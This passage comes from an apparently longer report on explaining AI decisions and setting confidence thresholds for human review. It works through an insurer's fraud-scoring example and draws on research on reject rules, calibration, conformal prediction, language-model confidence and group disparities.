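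For the water-damage claim, useful records might include the model's version and inputs, the reason for choosing the threshold, and what the specialist had read before seeing the score. An ombudsman could use them to work out who had made a mistake, which is most of what assigning responsibility requires, but wouldn't know why the model returned 91% instead of 30%. If the insurer has kept the model and inputs, an engineer can rerun the case and probe it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that AI systems don't store this information automatically, so the organisation has to plan to record it before any dispute arises.

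### Choosing a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using interpretable models. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

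Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk that someone will reoffend. COMPAS may use more than 130 pieces of information, but an algorithm that searches for simple rules produced a list of three that predicted about as accurately on data from Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

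Anyone can see what is objectionable in that list, starting with its use of sex. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent rule for allocating donor organs that is otherwise fair but marks down patients who drive red sports cars. They conclude that understanding a rule isn't enough to make people trust it. That is true, but people could object to the sports car criterion only because they could read the rule.

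A common reply to Rudin is that interpretable models are less accurate, but Canada's banking supervisor has cast doubt on this, and several studies that Buijsman cites found no clear trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The kind of data is a bigger obstacle. Babic and colleagues favour simple models for critical decisions, but say such models are difficult to build for text, images and other data with very many variables. Rudin's advice applies to an insurer that scores claims from a few dozen form fields, but if the model also analyses photographs of the wet ceiling, an interpretable version may not exist.

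### Whether reviewers and opaque systems do well together

Buijsman argues that explanations matter even to someone who cares only about outcomes. A person usually reads a high-risk system's output and makes the final decision, so the outcome depends on the accuracy of that decision. People often ignore good advice and follow bad advice. In one experiment, participants trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews did no better with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time than they did without it. Good explanations should help people avoid both mistakes by letting them check whether the system relied on the right features.

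The obvious reply, which Buijsman concedes, is that the usual explanation methods bring little or no improvement in experiments. Buijsman responds that these methods don't help people understand the system either, so the experiments are weak evidence about the effects of real understanding. That may be so, but it makes the claim hard to test. If explanations that don't help reviewers don't count as proper explanations, no experiment could show that explanations are useless. Buijsman's stronger evidence is a few studies in which explanations designed for the particular task made the output easier to check and reduced overreliance.

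Explanations might also help people correct mistakes afterwards. Tesla's driving software once mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light, and people could guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour without looking inside the network. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose from outputs alone. Developers who don't know why a model failed may retrain it on more data without being able to tell whether they have removed the fault. Buijsman sees some promise in research that isolates the parts of a network behind a particular behaviour, but notes that changing those parts can have unpredictable effects.

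Buijsman also accepts a limit on this argument. If an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to prefer a less accurate process that people can explain. Organisations can therefore test this part of the dispute, but they need to measure how the reviewer and the system perform together, not just the model's accuracy.

### What organisations owe the people affected

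Many people care about more than outcomes. A guilty defendant could reasonably object to a trial in which the judge refused to hear the defence, even though hearing it wouldn't have changed the verdict. Several philosophers whom Buijsman discusses make related arguments about AI. Vredenburgh (2022) bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, which requires people to understand the rules that apply to them, so they can pursue their goals, and to know what went wrong, so they can hold someone to account. Lazar (2024) holds that when an organisation uses AI to make decisions about people, its power over them is legitimate only if it gives explanations, even when the decisions are good.

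An organisation could respond by publishing its model's purpose, accuracy and bias, and how well human oversight works. Buijsman, who has proposed such a scheme, thinks it would help people object to a system as a whole. It has the same gap for individual decisions as the Geneva Association's suggestion to explain only the general set-up.

Babic and colleagues argue that organisations owe people a justification instead of an explanation. They draw on a distinction in the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which actually move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of acting. In their example, a man gives blood because he fears he has a blood-borne disease and knows the donation service will test for it. This explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk. Courts already separate the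 two kinds of reason. An American appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and doesn't normally investigate what actually motivated the trial judge.

Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, a patient an algorithm has placed low on the kidney waiting list. An explanation from LIME would hold only near Tom's case, and he still wouldn't know whether it was right for other patients to go first. To answer that, someone has to make a moral argument about factors such as need and the chance of a successful transplant, and show that race played no part. The researchers think people should make this argument and doubt that machines could. They wouldn't require a justification for every automated decision. Justifying each trade by a financial algorithm would make no sense, for example, and in some cases people might have to apply for a justification.

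*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) supports part of this view. Explaining an action by the agent's reasons assumes an agent with recognisable beliefs and concerns, and a black-box model isn't one. The output of an explanation tool is better understood as a causal account, and presenting it as a reason could create false expectations and lead people to rely on it too much. If so, even a perfectly accurate SHAP chart wouldn't give the policyholder the kind of reason one person can give another.

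The comparison with appeal courts has a weakness, however. An appeal judge reviews reasons from someone who heard the evidence, whereas an organisation using an opaque model has to come up with a justification after the result, and can choose whichever respectable argument fits. A lender does much the same when it selects a harmless counterfactual for its refusal letter. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that organisations can produce false justifications, but answer that a stated justification at least gives others something to scrutinise.

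The insurer could probably justify investigating all claims with high scores, if this catches a lot of fraud and delays only a few honest customers. But to justify refusing this particular policyholder, it needs evidence about the claim itself, such as a forged invoice. A justification can therefore replace an explanation fairly well when an organisation is sharing out something scarce, such as kidneys, under a general policy. If the decision amounts to an accusation, someone has to establish the facts first.

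### Keeping the model out of the final decision

Buijsman proposes using opaque systems only where people can explain the final decision without referring to the model. One system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests hypotheses and further tests to doctors instead of predicting whether a patient has the condition. Doctors can then explain the diagnosis entirely from the test results.

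Another of Buijsman's examples, which Zerilli and colleagues described in 2019, comes from health insurance. A model scores every claim, and the insurer automatically pays those that score high enough, with regular checks on accuracy. An employee evaluates the rest without AI assistance, treating them as complicated cases that need human attention, and the insurer ends up paying a sizable portion of them. Nobody is likely to contest an automatic payment, and every refusal is made by a person who can explain it.

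This is a convincing answer to the demand for reasons, but it works by restricting what the model does, which has drawbacks. The insurer gives up the model's help in the hardest cases, where it might have been more accurate than the employee. Also, nobody can explain why a claim wasn't paid automatically. If the model sends more claims from one postcode to an employee, honest customers there will wait longer for their money, and the pattern will be visible only in statistics. Employees may also work out what it means when a claim is sent to them, and could start to treat "complicated" claims as suspicious.

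### What experts and the public prefer

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of 30 AI experts whether "effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems", and 77% disagreed or strongly disagreed. Many said that oversight and explainability serve different purposes, or that oversight depends on explainability. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank warned that if people lack insight into how a system reaches its conclusions, oversight becomes superficial and reduces them to a rubber stamp.

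Panellists who hold this view are partly disputing the question's premise, because they doubt that oversight can be effective without explanations. A poll can't show whether they are right. This poll also covered only human oversight, not testing or interfaces that make reviewers judge for themselves. One practical check suggested in the accompanying article is to compare how often reviewers reject outputs in practice and in testing.

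About seven panellists were not among the 77% who rejected the statement, and several of the published comments would support their position. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called explainability a fallacy because AI systems now rival the human brain in complexity. Teemu Roos of the University of Helsinki said modern systems are often too complex for anyone to describe their behaviour clearly. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered wanted people to specify what needs explaining, to whom and for what purpose.

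Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute took a middle position, arguing that oversight doesn't remove the need for explainability, but that explainability is sometimes impossible, which makes strong oversight and domain expertise critical. The IAIS takes a similar approach in its exception for highly complex systems, treating safeguards as the best response to a missing explanation without claiming that the explanation was never needed.

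Members of the public seem more willing to do without explanations, at least in medicine. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer and colleagues (2021) report on two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 people who met for five days. In each of four scenarios, the jurors voted for one of three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donor kidneys to patients, but valued explainability at least as much as accuracy for screening job applicants and selecting offenders for rehabilitation. They wanted people to be able to learn from decisions and improve their prospects, and thought explanations would make bias easier to find and fix.

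Refusing an insurance claim for suspected fraud is probably more like rejecting a job applicant than diagnosing a stroke. Patients and doctors both want the right diagnosis, but an insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, so the policyholder has more reason to ask for an explanation. Because there were only 36 jurors, their votes are better evidence of how people reason after several days of discussion than of national opinion.

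Nussberger and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in AI*, conducted seven studies with 2,475 participants. People considered interpretability more important when the stakes were high and resources were scarce, but under those conditions they chose accuracy if they couldn't have both. The juries also had to weigh accuracy against interpretability. If Rudin is right that organisations can often have both, these results show what people would sacrifice if they had to, but don't justify skipping the search for an interpretable model.

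### Which purposes each safeguard could serve

The table compares the five purposes of an explanation with the three safeguards. It assumes that each safeguard works as intended: reviewers have the time and authority to disagree, the organisation learns the true outcomes of enough cases, and the interface gets reviewers to form their own view.

| Purpose of an explanation | Human review of doubtful cases | Continuous testing | Interfaces that make reviewers judge |
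|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Partly: only in the cases that reach a person | Partly: measures how common errors are, but can't identify every wrong output | Partly: helps reviewers notice errors in the cases they see |
| Detecting discrimination | Hardly: a reviewer sees one case at a time | Yes, if the organisation has data on the relevant groups | Hardly: the reviewer still sees one case at a time |
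| Contesting or changing an outcome | Yes, if the reviewer can state independent grounds and reverse the decision | No: error rates don't address an individual complaint | Partly: can get the reviewer to record grounds that the person can challenge |
| Assigning responsibility | Partly: identifies who decided, but the fault may lie with the developer or manager | Partly: shows what the organisation knew, or could have known, about errors | Partly: can record the reviewer's view before the AI output appeared |
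| Earning deserved trust | Partly: depends on whether reviewers really correct errors | Yes, for the system as a whole, if outsiders can check the results | Partly: only if tests show that reviewers decide better |

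## How to set a confidence threshold for human review

The best review threshold depends on what an error costs, what a review costs and how good the reviewers are. An insurer that can estimate these can calculate its threshold instead of picking a round number such as 90%.

### Chow's reject rule

Engineers who built machines to read printed characters faced this problem in the 1950s. A machine that can't make out a character can either guess or reject the character and leave it to a person. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other.

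Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, reject a case if the probability of its most likely answer is below a threshold, which depends on the relative costs of an error and a rejection. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the threshold as 1 − c when an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. If handing a case to a person costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine should reject anything at or below 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same 80% threshold to show that the exact probability often doesn't matter, because the machine accepts a case at 88% just as it does at 96%. The probability estimates therefore need to be most accurate near the threshold.

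Chow's rule gives the best possible trade-off only if the probabilities are exactly right, and in practice they are estimates. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) proposed a separate threshold for each possible answer. They tested this on a classifier that labelled each pixel in aerial and radar data from English farmland as one of five classes, including sugar beet and potatoes. For the same share of rejected pixels, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test data they used for the comparison, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust.

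An insurer has another reason to use separate thresholds, because refusing an honest claim and paying a fraudulent one cost different amounts. It might let the system pay claims at 90% confidence but require much higher confidence to refuse them.

### More reviews, fewer automated errors

A selective classifier is a system that answers some cases and passes on the rest. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes its performance by coverage, the share of cases it handles by itself, and selective risk, the average loss on those cases. If every error counts the same, selective risk is the error rate. Raising the threshold lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. It usually lowers the error rate among the automated cases too, but only if more confident answers are more often right.

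*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two methods for choosing a position on this trade-off. An organisation can set a maximum error rate and automate as many cases as that allows, or fix the share of cases to automate and look for the lowest error rate. An insurer whose specialists have time to review only 2,000 claims a month has to use the second method, whatever error rate it would prefer.

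*Sem-Detect* (2026), a system for detecting AI-written peer reviews, shows the trade-off working well. With a threshold of 0.80, it classified 79% of reviews automatically, with an accuracy of 94.7%, and passed the rest to people. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a system that looks for defects on industrial surfaces, used a threshold that didn't suit its scores. The threshold of 0.90 sent 237 of 270 test cases, or 88%, to human review to catch two errors. The model was badly underconfident. In the 14 cases with confidence below 0.60, its average confidence was 51%, but it was right in 12 of them. The other two were the only errors, so a threshold of 0.60 would have caught both with 14 reviews instead of 237. Nobody could have known that before the test, and two errors are too few to set a threshold on, but looking at the scores would have shown that 0.90 was far too cautious.

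Ideally, people would review exactly the cases that the model gets wrong, but even a well-chosen threshold misses some of these and flags others that the model got right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) traces this shortfall to three causes: some cases are inherently uncertain, the model is an imperfect approximation, and the confidence score ranks cases in the wrong order. An insurer can improve the ranking and perhaps the model, but a better score won't resolve a claim when the file lacks the necessary evidence.

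### When a review is worth its cost

Chow's rule gives each rejection a fixed cost and ignores what happens afterwards. An organisation that sends cases to people also needs to consider how often those people are wrong, and how often they simply agree with the AI. The calculation needs five quantities:

- p is the chance that the AI's answer is right, according to a calibrated score.
- L is the loss from a wrong decision.
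- c is the cost of a review.
- h is the reviewer's own error rate when judging independently.
- r is the chance that the reviewer simply adopts the AI's answer.

If the insurer acts on the AI's answer without a review, its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it orders a review, it pays c in every case. With probability r the reviewer adopts the AI's answer, which is wrong with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the reviewer decides independently and is wrong with probability h. The expected loss with a review is therefore:

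c + L[r(1 − p) + (1 − r)h]

Review pays when this is less than (1 − p)L. Moving the term with r(1 − p) to the other side gives (1 − r)(1 − p)L > c + (1 − r)hL. Dividing by (1 − r)L then gives the rule:

1 − p > h + (c/L)/(1 − r)

A review is worthwhile only if the AI's chance of being wrong exceeds the reviewer's by enough to cover the cost of the review. The required margin grows as the reviewer copies the AI more often. If r is 1, a review is never worthwhile, because the insurer spends c and gets the AI's answer back.

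If the reviewer never errs and never copies, the rule reduces to Chow's. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives the version without copying for systems that read invoices and bank statements, using one figure for all the errors that remain after review. Splitting that figure into h and r matters to an insurer because better training might reduce h, while r depends more on what the reviewer sees and when.

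Suppose a wrong decision costs the insurer €400 and a review costs €12, so c/L is 0.03. The threshold then depends on the reviewer:

| Reviewer | h | r | Review if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong, as Chow's rule assumes | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Wrong in 5% of cases, always independent | 0.05 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Wrong in 5% of cases, adopts the AI's answer 70% of the time | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Wrong in 20% of cases, always independent | 0.20 | 0 | 0.77 |
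| Wrong in 20% of cases, adopts the AI's answer 70% of the time | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

If the insurer refused the water-damage claim on its 91% fraud score alone, the expected loss would be 9% of €400, or €36. A review by an independent specialist with a 5% error rate would reduce it to €32, including the €12 fee, so the review is just worth paying for. If the specialist adopts the AI's answer 70% of the time, the expected loss with a review is €43.20, and the review is no longer worth paying for.

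According to the rule, an insurer that finds its specialists always agreeing with the AI should send them fewer claims until it has made them more independent, even though sending more might seem safer. Greater independence would also make each review worth more. For a claim on which the AI has only a 60% chance of being right, an independent specialist saves the insurer €128, while one who copies the AI 70% of the time saves €30.

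For simplicity, the rule assumes that r is the same for right and wrong answers. Reviewers may adopt a sound answer more readily than an absurd one, in which case a review is worth more than the formula suggests. Experiments that compare how often people follow correct and incorrect advice can supply better figures.

The reviewer's error rate is the hardest number to estimate and the most likely to mislead. A specialist who is wrong in 5% of all claims may be wrong in 20% of the doubtful ones, because a claim with a vague plumber's report and no photographs is hard for anyone to judge. The threshold for an independent reviewer then falls from 0.92 to 0.77. An insurer that used the 5% figure would pay to review every claim between the two thresholds and end up with worse decisions. At 85% confidence, for instance, the AI would be wrong in 15% of cases and the specialist in 20%. The insurer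 therefore has to measure h on claims near the threshold, not on the whole caseload.

### Errors above the threshold

Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims, and the system passes 8,000 of them without review because its confidence score is high. If it is right about 98% of these, it makes 160 wrong decisions that no reviewer sees, which cost €64,000 at €400 each. If it is right about only 95%, it makes 400 wrong decisions, which cost €160,000.

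The insurer may not be able to tell which of these situations it is in. Its specialists work only on the other 2,000 claims, so the override rate can stay the same while errors among the automated claims more than double. Complaints may reveal some honest claims that were refused, but not fraudulent claims that were paid. To find out, the insurer needs to check a random sample of the automated claims.

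Reviewing all 8,000 claims would cost €96,000, and if the specialists decided each one independently with a 5% error rate, they would make 400 errors. That is no better than the system at 95% accuracy and much worse than the system at 98%. The specialists would probably do better on easy claims than on average, but they would need an error rate below 2% to improve on the more accurate system.

### Measuring and repairing calibration

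All this depends on p being a real probability. To check this, an organisation sorts past cases with known outcomes into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 claims, sorted into two bins. In the first bin, of 600 claims, the average confidence was 95% and about 92% of the answers were right. In the second, of 400, the figures were 75% and 65%. The gaps are 3 and 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8 points, or 0.058.

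The result depends partly on how the analyst draws the bins. The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The squared difference is about 0.90 for a wrong answer given with 95% confidence and about 0.30 for one given with 55% confidence.

Besides good calibration, a review threshold needs discrimination, meaning that right answers tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. A model that is right 81% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 81% is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also distinguishes calibration from discrimination and measures both.

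A model's confidence scores can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a small language model answer reading questions and asked it how confident it was. Its stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.07, but it took just eight different values across 10,705 answers, and these hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the gate let through nearly every answer, including the mistakes.

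Alves and Vermeersch then trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer was right. Its ECE was 0.22, which looks much worse, but it was far better at ranking the answers. With the same threshold, it accepted 76% of the correct answers, and 95% of the answers it accepted were right. An organisation that chose between the two scores by ECE alone would pick the useless one. Alves and Vermeersch, who work for the company Egen AI, tested a single 2-billion-parameter model, and about 98% of the graded answers came from one dataset. The classifier transferred only modestly to other datasets, so an insurer would have to train one on its own claims.

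Miscalibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer neural networks were often badly calibrated even as their accuracy improved, and that temperature scaling was the simplest remedy and, surprisingly often, the most effective. The method rescales all of a model's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out cases. This can lower an inflated 97% confidence to a realistic 90% without changing the model's answers. It can't fix poor discrimination, because rescaling the scores doesn't fix a bad ranking of cases.

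The repair may not last either. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed. Such changes can therefore make the threshold unreliable as well as the model, so the insurer has to recheck both.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to reject a case: ambiguity, where similar cases have had different outcomes, and novelty, where the training data contains nothing similar. Most ordinary classifiers learn only how to tell one answer from another, so their confidence scores can reveal ambiguity but are a poor guide to novelty. A fraud model trained without any claims for leaking home batteries may still classify one with 97% confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues describe separate filters that compare each new case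 with the training data and reject it if it is too different, whatever the confidence score. An insurer may well need such a filter alongside its threshold.

### Learning which cases a person handles better

Using a single threshold assumes that the reviewer is equally good at every kind of case. Suppose a specialist is wrong about 3% of storm claims but 25% of claims that depend on a forged invoice, and the AI is 85% confident in its answer on one claim of each kind. With the same costs as before and no copying, a claim should go to the specialist if the AI's chance of error is more than 3 percentage points above the specialist's. The AI's chance of error is 15% on each claim, so the specialist should review the storm claim, where the cutoff is 6%, but not the invoice claim, where it is 28%.

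Learning to defer trains a system to make such distinctions. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras and colleagues introduced the idea of training a model to take account of the person who receives the cases it passes on. The model learns from examples of that person's decisions as well as from the correct answers, and the training penalises mistakes made by the model and the person as a team.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that the method of Madras and colleagues learned never to defer in an image experiment. The model's error on the training data shrank towards zero while the simulated expert's stayed the same, so deferring never seemed worthwhile. Mozannar and Sontag designed a different training objective and tested it on photographs of 100 kinds of object. The model alone was right 79% of the time, while the simulated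 expert was right 94% of the time on the kinds it knew and guessed at random on the others. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 of the 100 kinds, the new method was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than a plain confidence threshold.

That gain is modest, and the conditions suit the method because a simulated expert never gets tired or changes jobs. To train such a system, the insurer would need many claims with known outcomes that its specialists had decided without seeing the AI's answer. It would have to collect more whenever the team changed. A separate threshold for each type of claim, based on measured error rates, might achieve much of the benefit with less data.

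### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each case a set of candidate answers instead of a single one, and chooses the threshold so that, over many cases, the sets miss the right answer no more often than a chosen limit. In *Careful Judge* (2026), the AI decides a case if the set contains one answer, and a person decides if it contains every possible answer.

Suppose the insurer wants the AI to wrongly decide at most 2% of all claims. It takes 1,000 past claims with known outcomes that it didn't use for training. Each claim gets a score of zero if the AI was right and a score equal to the AI's confidence if it was wrong. The insurer sets the threshold so that at most 19 of the 1,000 scores lie above it (19 instead of 20 because of a small correction for the sample size). The AI decides new claims when its confidence is above the threshold, and specialists review the rest.

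The guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence scores. If the scores are poor, the method sends more cases to people but still keeps to the limit. The guarantee does assume that new cases resemble the old ones closely enough that shuffling them together would make no difference. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) warns about this assumption and adds that the guarantee may also fail where people disagree about the right answer. Both problems could easily arise with insurance claims.

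The 2% is a share of all claims, including those that specialists review, so the error rate among automated claims can be higher. For 10,000 claims, 2% is 200 wrong decisions, which is 2.5% of the automated claims if 8,000 go through automatically, but 10% if only 2,000 do. An insurer that wants to limit errors among the automated claims has to set its limit on those claims. The promise is also an average, so it can hold overall while the system does much worse for some kinds of customer.

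For tasks with more than two possible answers, the reviewer can use the set as a shortlist. *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026) notes that the list must stay short to avoid burdening the people it is supposed to help.

### How far to trust a language model's confidence

A fraud classifier outputs a score, but a language model that reads a claims file and writes "this claim looks suspicious" doesn't give a probability that the whole answer is right. To estimate one, the insurer can ask the model how sure it is, use the probabilities the model assigned to the words it chose, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that signals such as word probabilities and stated confidence are not interchangeable, and that a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly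 on the other.

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, but the scores tend to be too high. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. Overconfidence was greatest on difficult questions, while most models were underconfident on easy ones. In the hardest version of one task, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, average confidence was 34% although the true chance of success was under 10%. This is a problem for a review threshold, which needs to catch the difficult cases.

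Some models do much better than others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which only someone who had been at a particular place could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Guessing at random with 25% confidence in every answer would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A cheaper version of a good model can therefore need a very different threshold. The Brier score rewards accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration, so the ranking doesn't measure calibration alone.

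A deeper problem may be that stated confidence reflects a model's willingness to commit to an answer more than the answer's correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, let models either commit to an answer or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted that choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The part of stated confidence that word probabilities couldn't account for was almost useless for predicting correctness. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave some wrong answers a confidence near zero when a user supplied them, but up to 60% when the answers were their own.

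Researchers with access to a model's internals can correct some of this. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads an internal signal of accuracy and adjusts the stated confidence to match it. The method improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. An insurer that rents a model from a vendor usually can't use it because it doesn't have that access.

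Measuring agreement across repeated answers doesn't require such access. One measure, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning, so that "burst pipe" and "the pipe broke" count as the same, and calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prompting alone doesn't reliably remove overconfidence, but that combining repeated answers with stated confidence can help.

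The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each question and separated errors that varied from errors that were repeated. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. Semantic entropy detected varying errors well, scoring 0.88 for one Llama model on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.46 on the errors that model repeated. An insurer that automated every claim for which the model always gave the same answer would let all the repeated errors through.

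A second model can help catch errors because different models tend to make different ones. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a Qwen model consistently repeated an error. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding evidence from the second model's internal state. However, both models were open and are now fairly old, and newer models trained on similar data may share more errors.

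Stated confidence isn't always the worst choice. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared these methods for marking students' short answers and found that stated confidence was better calibrated than repeated sampling. But when the limit on errors was 5%, even the best runs could automate only about 11% to 20% of the marking, so people would still have to do most of it.

Confidence can also be estimated from past human decisions. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a method for models that work out from patients' records which successive courses of treatment the patients received. The method assigns more confidence to an answer if doctors have reviewed many similar cases and agreed with one another. In a simulation, it reached a 5% error rate with 28% fewer reviews than using the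 model's stated confidence, and 46% fewer than reviewing cases in random order. This seems promising for claims too, since insurers have large archives of decided cases, but a person would still need to review claims unlike any in the archive and types of claim that specialists have always got wrong in the same way.

### Cases that need a person at any confidence

Under this formula, even a very large loss doesn't justify reviewing every case. If a wrong decision costs €40,000 instead of €400, the threshold for an independent reviewer with a 5% error rate rises only from 0.92 to just under 0.95. It never exceeds 0.95, because above that level the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than the AI.

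A large potential loss justifies a better review. If the insurer spends €200 per review instead of €12, the specialist can call the plumber and inspect the flat, which might reduce the specialist's error rate to 1%. With €40,000 at stake, the confidence threshold would then be 0.985.

Organisations also have reasons to distrust very high scores. To treat 99.9% as a real probability, an organisation needs evidence that the model errs less than once in a thousand such cases. Lonkar calculates that even if a test finds no errors, it takes about 2,995 independent cases to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 0.1%. Invoices from the same supplier or pages from the same bank statement aren't independent, so a test that includes them needs more cases. An insurer that sees 50 large claims a year will never have that evidence. It can't rule out that the model is wrong on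 2% of them, so it might reasonably send them all to a careful specialist.

Some errors are serious enough to stop automation even if average accuracy is high. Lonkar gives the example of a system that reads a payroll payment of 480,000 as money coming in instead of going out. Nearly every character is right, so the usual accuracy measure barely changes, but the account is badly wrong. Lonkar proposes separate limits for such errors, which a system must meet before it may process anything automatically. A document also goes to a person if it fails a check, for example because the running balance doesn't add up.

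Review can also be mandatory for reasons unrelated to expected loss. If the water-damage claim had a score of 97%, the formula would let the system refuse it automatically, but the policyholder would be just as unable to rebut that score as one of 91%. An insurer that has to justify its refusals should therefore use the threshold only to decide which claims it pays without review, as in the health insurance example from Zerilli and colleagues.

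### Thresholds that help some groups more than others

A score can be calibrated overall and wrong for a particular group. Suppose that a model gives a set of claims 90% confidence, and that 90% of these claims come from one group and 10% from another. The model is right 91% of the time for the first group and 81% for the second. Its average accuracy is exactly 90%, so the problem doesn't show up in the usual check of overall calibration. With a threshold of 0.85, all these claims go through automatically, although those from the second group should go to a person.

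Raising the threshold may not fix this. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets in which models had learned misleading shortcuts. In one, models looked for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and then miss the condition in patients who don't have one yet, who most need a diagnosis.

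On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models answered fewer of the cases they were unsure about. The results were much less encouraging for the group with the lowest accuracy. When a model identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for that group fell as the threshold rose, because the model was more confident when it was wrong. On a language task, accuracy rose for every group, but by different amounts. When the model answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

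The fraud model could behave the same way. If most past frauds involved new policies, it may have learned to give a high fraud score to any claim made soon after a policy began. An honest customer whose pipe bursts four months into a policy would then get a high score with high confidence, and raising the threshold would send claims scored with less confidence to a specialist before this one.

Jones and colleagues had more success with models trained to be about equally accurate for every group before any threshold was applied. Raising the threshold on those models improved accuracy for all groups. This training requires knowing which group each past case belongs to, but an insurer may not have recorded this or even thought of the group. An insurer can easily identify new policyholders from its records, but would struggle to identify people who can't get a plumber to write a report.

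## Experiments comparing AI advice with and without explanations

People who get an AI system's advice with explanations often make no better decisions than people who get the same advice without them. Researchers have made this comparison many times to test whether explanations help reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. In several experiments, people who got explanations agreed with the AI more, even when it was wrong. Explanations most clearly helped when people could check them quickly.

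### Screening proposals with and without a written rationale

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment on screening real submissions to MIT Solve, which runs a global challenge for projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals. It compared three conditions: no AI, a language model's recommendation to pass or reject the proposal, and the same recommendation with a written rationale. Four human experts supplied the benchmark.

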